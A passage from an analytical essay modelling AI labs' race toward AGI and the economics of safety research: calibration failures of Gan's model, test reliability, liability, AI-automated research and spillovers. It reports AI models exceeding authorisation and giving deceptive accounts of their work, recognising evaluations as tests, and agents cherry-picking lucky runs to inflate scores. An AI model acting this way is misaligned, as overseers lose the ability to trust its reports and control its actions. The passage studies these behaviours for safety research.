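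In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, since each laboratory still gains as much as before from arriving early. Making the commitments law would not change this. The accord could reduce the danger by making laboratories do more safety research, but they would respond by speeding up. If every laboratory raised safety from 5 to 25 percent of compute, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower that chance to 4 percent.

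The size of that response is doubtful. Putting 25 percent of compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research leaves none for customers, which the model allows because it omits customer revenue from the laboratories' payoff. Real companies need that revenue and would probably speed up less, so audits that led to more safety work might lower the risk by more than Gan calculates.

Gan's laboratories also choose one research share for the whole takeoff period and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, laboratories can react to each other, and outside inspection helps them slow down together. The accord's auditors could provide this inspection if they shared what they learned about each company's progress, but the accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

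### Where the calibration fails

For some inputs, the race version of the model can't reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain, because three laboratories never settle on a 50 percent research share, however strong the contest between them.

One such case is a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months. The same 75 percent risk is then spread over fewer months, so each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous. Going faster shortens the time spent at that level, so a laboratory has less reason to slow down. If Gan instead keeps the strength of the contest from the 18-month case, the laboratories put 95 percent of their compute into capability research. The AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months, so this failure occurs in part of the range that the group considers likely.

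The fit also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. A month's delay then reduces the risk so little that laboratories would put more than half of their compute into capability research even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk. These estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average, but a laboratory that applied them to its own plans would not slow to the common pace just because the contest had ended.

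Safety research can also be too weak for the model to work. The model cannot be fitted if a 12-month pause at the start would leave a risk above 49 percent, or if state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the total, because waiting then adds more danger. When Gan halves the productivity of safety research and keeps the strength of the contest fixed, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all three laboratories choose the same share.

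## Where safety research differs from an ordinary invention

Anyone can rerun Gan's model with different risk figures, but that wouldn't fix the assumptions shared by nearly all the models, from the patent races onward. In these models, an inventor can tell when an invention works, expects a reward for it, and gets results at a rate that economists can estimate from earlier projects. The inventor's work also doesn't bring the deadline closer. These assumptions are all doubtful for AI safety research.

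### Knowing when a method works

The end of a race is harder to identify in safety research than in a patent race, which ends on the date of the patent. A method for keeping AI under control may pass every test on today's systems and then fail on a stronger one.

Suppose sound safety methods appear at a rate of 5 percent a year, flawed methods that look just as good appear at the same rate, and the AGI hazard is 10 percent a year. If researchers stop as soon as they think they have a solution, they will stop before AGI half the time, but the chance that they stop before AGI with a sound method is only a quarter. If they kept working, the chance of finding a sound method before AGI would be one third, as in the first section. If they still stopped at the first apparent solution but had tests that catch four out of five flawed methods, their chance of stopping with a sound method would rise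 from 25 to 31 percent.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed safety tests. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that OpenAI found what it considered high levels of deception.

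The tests worked in this case because they found a fault before release. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a test never fails a safe one. If the test catches 30 percent of unsafe models, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to only 59 percent. If it catches 90 percent, a pass raises the chance to 91 percent.

Tests may catch only a small share of the faults that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company had given to some of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

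Models may also recognise a test. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's standard tests as tests 99.72 percent of the time. When OpenAI imitated real use more closely, the rate fell to 5.12 percent, about the same as the rate at which the model mistook ordinary requests for tests. OpenAI reported that this closer imitation predicted most risks well but was wrong by a factor of ten or more about one kind of cheating. The method helps with current systems, but nobody can yet imitate the use of AGI.

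In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it aspires to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, before it continues any major training run of a certain type. It doubts that these arguments can easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

The more recent models don't assume that safety research succeeds at a single moment. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of a good outcome rises gradually with preparedness, and in Gan's, the hazard falls gradually as safety knowledge grows. This answers the objection about dates, but someone still has to know how much safety knowledge there is. A laboratory under Gan's cap on risk that overestimates its safety knowledge by 0.69 runs at twice the permitted hazard without noticing.

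A safety method has to be checked, as well as found, before AGI arrives. If checking takes two years on average, the chance of having a sound and tested method in time drops from 33 to 28 percent. Funders should therefore spend part of their budget on people who try to break methods that seem to work.

### What a firm earns from safety

The winner of a patent race can charge for the invention. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models what a company earns from making its AI safer. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake, not the provider.

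The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee, adds its own safety training if it wants to, and competes for customers. A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it, but the firms keep part of the gain through bargaining.

Suppose the firms pay by subscription and the provider can bargain for half of each firm's gain. Suppose the provider's general training data is also less useful for each firm's task than the firm's own data, so that quadrupling the amount only doubles the effect. If the firms also train the model themselves, the provider does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms make up the shortfall, but each pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them.

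Competition among the firms, however, encourages them to invest in safety, because each gains an advantage if its chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes. Tsoy finds that they generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

A regulator can raise safety investment by setting a minimum standard, fining firms for accidents or subsidising safety training. Standards and fines cut profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy avoids this but costs public money. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents and finds results similar to those of the main model.

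Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, where the lack of a prize for safety research matters most. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a disaster that killed all 340 million or so Americans would cost about $3,400 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only 0.03 percent of that, and there might be no one left to sue it. Liability would therefore have to be charged in advance, on the risk itself. At the same value per life, a laboratory that added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of such a disaster would owe $340 billion, though it would certainly dispute the estimate.

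A government or foundation could instead offer a prize for a safety method. If it paid for passing tests, it might get methods that pass the tests but don't work on later generations of AI. It could hold back part of the money until the method had worked on several of those generations, but some of those payments would come after AGI, when money might no longer be much of an incentive.

Firms have some reason to care about safety. OpenAI gave up a planned release because GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and gave false accounts of its work, but these faults also made it a worse product in ways customers would notice. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a fault that appears only in much stronger systems.

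The missing prize affects models that predict what AI companies will do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, companies count only their own lost profits. Models that advise a charitable funder are unaffected, because their prize is the benefit to the world, which the funder counts in full.

### How fast effort turns into results

A drug company can count its patents per research dollar, but there is no similar count of the risk that safety research removes. The 5 percent annual success rate in the examples is a round number, and the square-root rule is a convenient assumption. Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research is also based on a judgment.

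Uncertainty about the success rate matters even if the average is right. If safety research is equally likely to have a success rate of 1 or 9 percent a year, the average is still 5 percent. But if AGI has a hazard rate of 10 percent a year, the chance that safety research succeeds first drops from 33 to 28 percent, because the low rate reduces that chance by more than the high rate raises it.

The rate could also change quickly if AI systems do the research. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether they can.

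*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way of improving a trained model. The researchers compared the results with a recent method invented by people, which neither model had seen.

By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, or 15 percent after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs and reported the ones that scored well by chance, although they had noted that this would inflate the scores. Newer models that had probably learned of the human method in training still could not match it.

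In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of credit for each question, plus computing for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers graded the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts, which surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Their own reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents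 left more than half of their credit unspent.

The experiments covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. One question, about the personas that language models adopt, came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, so the result bears on safety work. But the graders judged whether the paper was publishable, not how much danger it removed.

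If these results hold, AI speeds up some parts of safety research much more than others. Suppose 60 percent of the time on a project goes to engineering and 40 percent to choosing questions and judging answers. Even if AI did all the engineering instantly, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. A funder who saves money for the takeoff period, hoping AI will then do safety research cheaply, is betting that AI will also learn to choose questions and judge answers.

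Capability research may gain more from the same AI, because much of it consists of raising a score that a computer can check. If AI doubled the AGI hazard to 20 percent a year and made safety research only 30 percent faster, the chance that safety comes first would fall from 33 to 25 percent. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is like this.

Better measurement will be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. R&D World reports that METR, the evaluation group where they work, put the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can handle at 71 hours under one treatment of the data, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not consider the figure robust. Epoch AI has made a first list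 of more than sixty AI research tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it, but the scores are its staff's judgment. Ho and Whitfill say the debate about how much a million AI researchers would speed up AI progress relies on weak data, and they call for experiments.

A modeller can sometimes avoid the problem by asking how productive safety research would need to be. For example, Gan gives the minimum productivity needed to keep both the risk cap and the deadline, so a regulator has to decide only whether the true productivity is higher or lower. Gan also looked for a fixed division of computing power that a regulator would regret least once it learned how safety research works. In the cases he tried, committing early to such a rule led to only small losses, except when safety work also advanced capability.

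### When safety work speeds up AI

Most of the models treat safety and capability as separate research programmes that compete for money or computing power. In practice, the same work often serves both.

Some safety research also advances AI capabilities. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers is one of the safety methods in Tsoy's model, and developers also use it to make chatbots more helpful. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment in which AI agents improved the training of a strong model supervised by a weaker one. Safety researchers study this kind of supervision because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, but the agents were scored on the strong model's performance. In Owen and Bye's test, agents inflated their results. Someone has to check everything such an agent reports, which makes it less useful for research, so a safety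 team that made agents report honestly would also speed up the laboratory's capability work.

Capabilities work can also benefit safety. OpenAI noticed that its long-running model became less reliable at remembering instructions as a task went on. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI said that its work on this problem also improved the model's alignment during long tasks. OpenAI's new tests came from failures it found in internal use, which only appeared because the model was capable enough to work for that long.

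Starting a safety project early can be worse than starting it late if the project also speeds up capability research. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the present speed of research, and the safety field adds one unit of knowledge a year. A funder can pay for one extra project, which adds one unit and makes all later safety research 10 percent faster. The project may also speed up capability research from the day it ends. The table shows how much safety knowledge exists when AGI arrives.

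| Speed-up of capability research | Project ends after year 1: AGI arrives | Safety knowledge | Project ends after year 9: AGI arrives | Safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 10 | 11.9 | year 10 | 11.1 |
| 10% | year 9.2 | 11.0 | year 9.9 | 11.0 |
| 25% | year 8.2 | 9.9 | year 9.8 | 10.9 |

Without the project, the total would be 10. With no spillover, doing the project early is better because it helps nine years of later research. At 10 percent spillover, the project speeds up both kinds of research equally, so its timing makes no difference. At 25 percent, doing it early is slightly harmful because AGI arrives almost two years sooner and the rest of the field loses that time, but the same project is still worth doing late.

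A funder can wait for a late date only if AGI's arrival is roughly predictable. If the AGI hazard h and the safety success rate s are both constant, the chance that safety research succeeds before AGI arrives is s/(s + h). A project that raises s from 5 to 6 percent and h from 10 to 12 percent leaves that chance at one third. Setting aside any other benefits, a project helps only if it raises s by a larger percentage than it raises h.

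A team could also do the work early and keep the results private until AGI is close. That limits the spillover, but it gives up the main benefit of an early start, since other safety teams can't build on results they haven't seen.

In some versions of Gan's model, safety research spills over into capability research, so a regulator who sets aside computing power for safety may also speed up capability research. Gan also notes that outsiders find it hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, so a company could relabel one as the other. Nobody has measured the spillovers, and a funder has to judge them project by project. They are probably small for work on inspecting what developers train and larger for work on new training methods.

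### A race that may happen once

Economists can test patent race models against records from industries where races recur, such as disk drives and drugs. The race to AGI may happen only once, and if it kills everyone, no one could use the outcome to correct the model.

A single safe outcome with AGI would be weak evidence about how large the risk had been. If one forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and another gives 50 percent, a safe outcome is only 1.9 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Ordinary products provide more data because companies release many of them. Thirty releases without a disaster would be good evidence that the risk per release is below about 10 percent, provided the next system resembles the earlier ones, which is not true of AGI.

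Some parts of the models are easier to test than others. Researchers can measure how research speed responds to computing power, how often tests miss faults that later appear in use, and how accurate past forecasts of AI progress were. These measurements would reduce uncertainty about the models' inputs, but the chance of catastrophe would remain a matter of judgment.

Modellers answer that they aren't trying to forecast. Even with guessed inputs, they can use a model to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and to rank options when the ranking doesn't depend on the guesses. For example, Gan asks who should give up computing power for safety research. Customers lose less if it is taken from them than if it is taken from capability research, provided they can use more than about 64 percent of all computing power once the takeoff period ends. That threshold is the same whether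 the risk at full speed is 75 or 25 percent, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on who should give up computing power.

Other inputs do move the threshold. If customers give up three times as much as in Gan's main case, the threshold passes 100 percent, and capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much computing power customers could use. The size of that sacrifice is therefore a useful fact to look for, and it is easier to establish than the probability of losing control of AI.

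Varying a model's inputs can't show whether something the model leaves out would change its ranking of projects. In the spillover example, a model with no term for capability ranks the early project above the late one whatever the safety benefit. A modeller who tried thousands of values might therefore take the ranking as strongly supported. The missing term takes only a few minutes to add once someone thinks of it.
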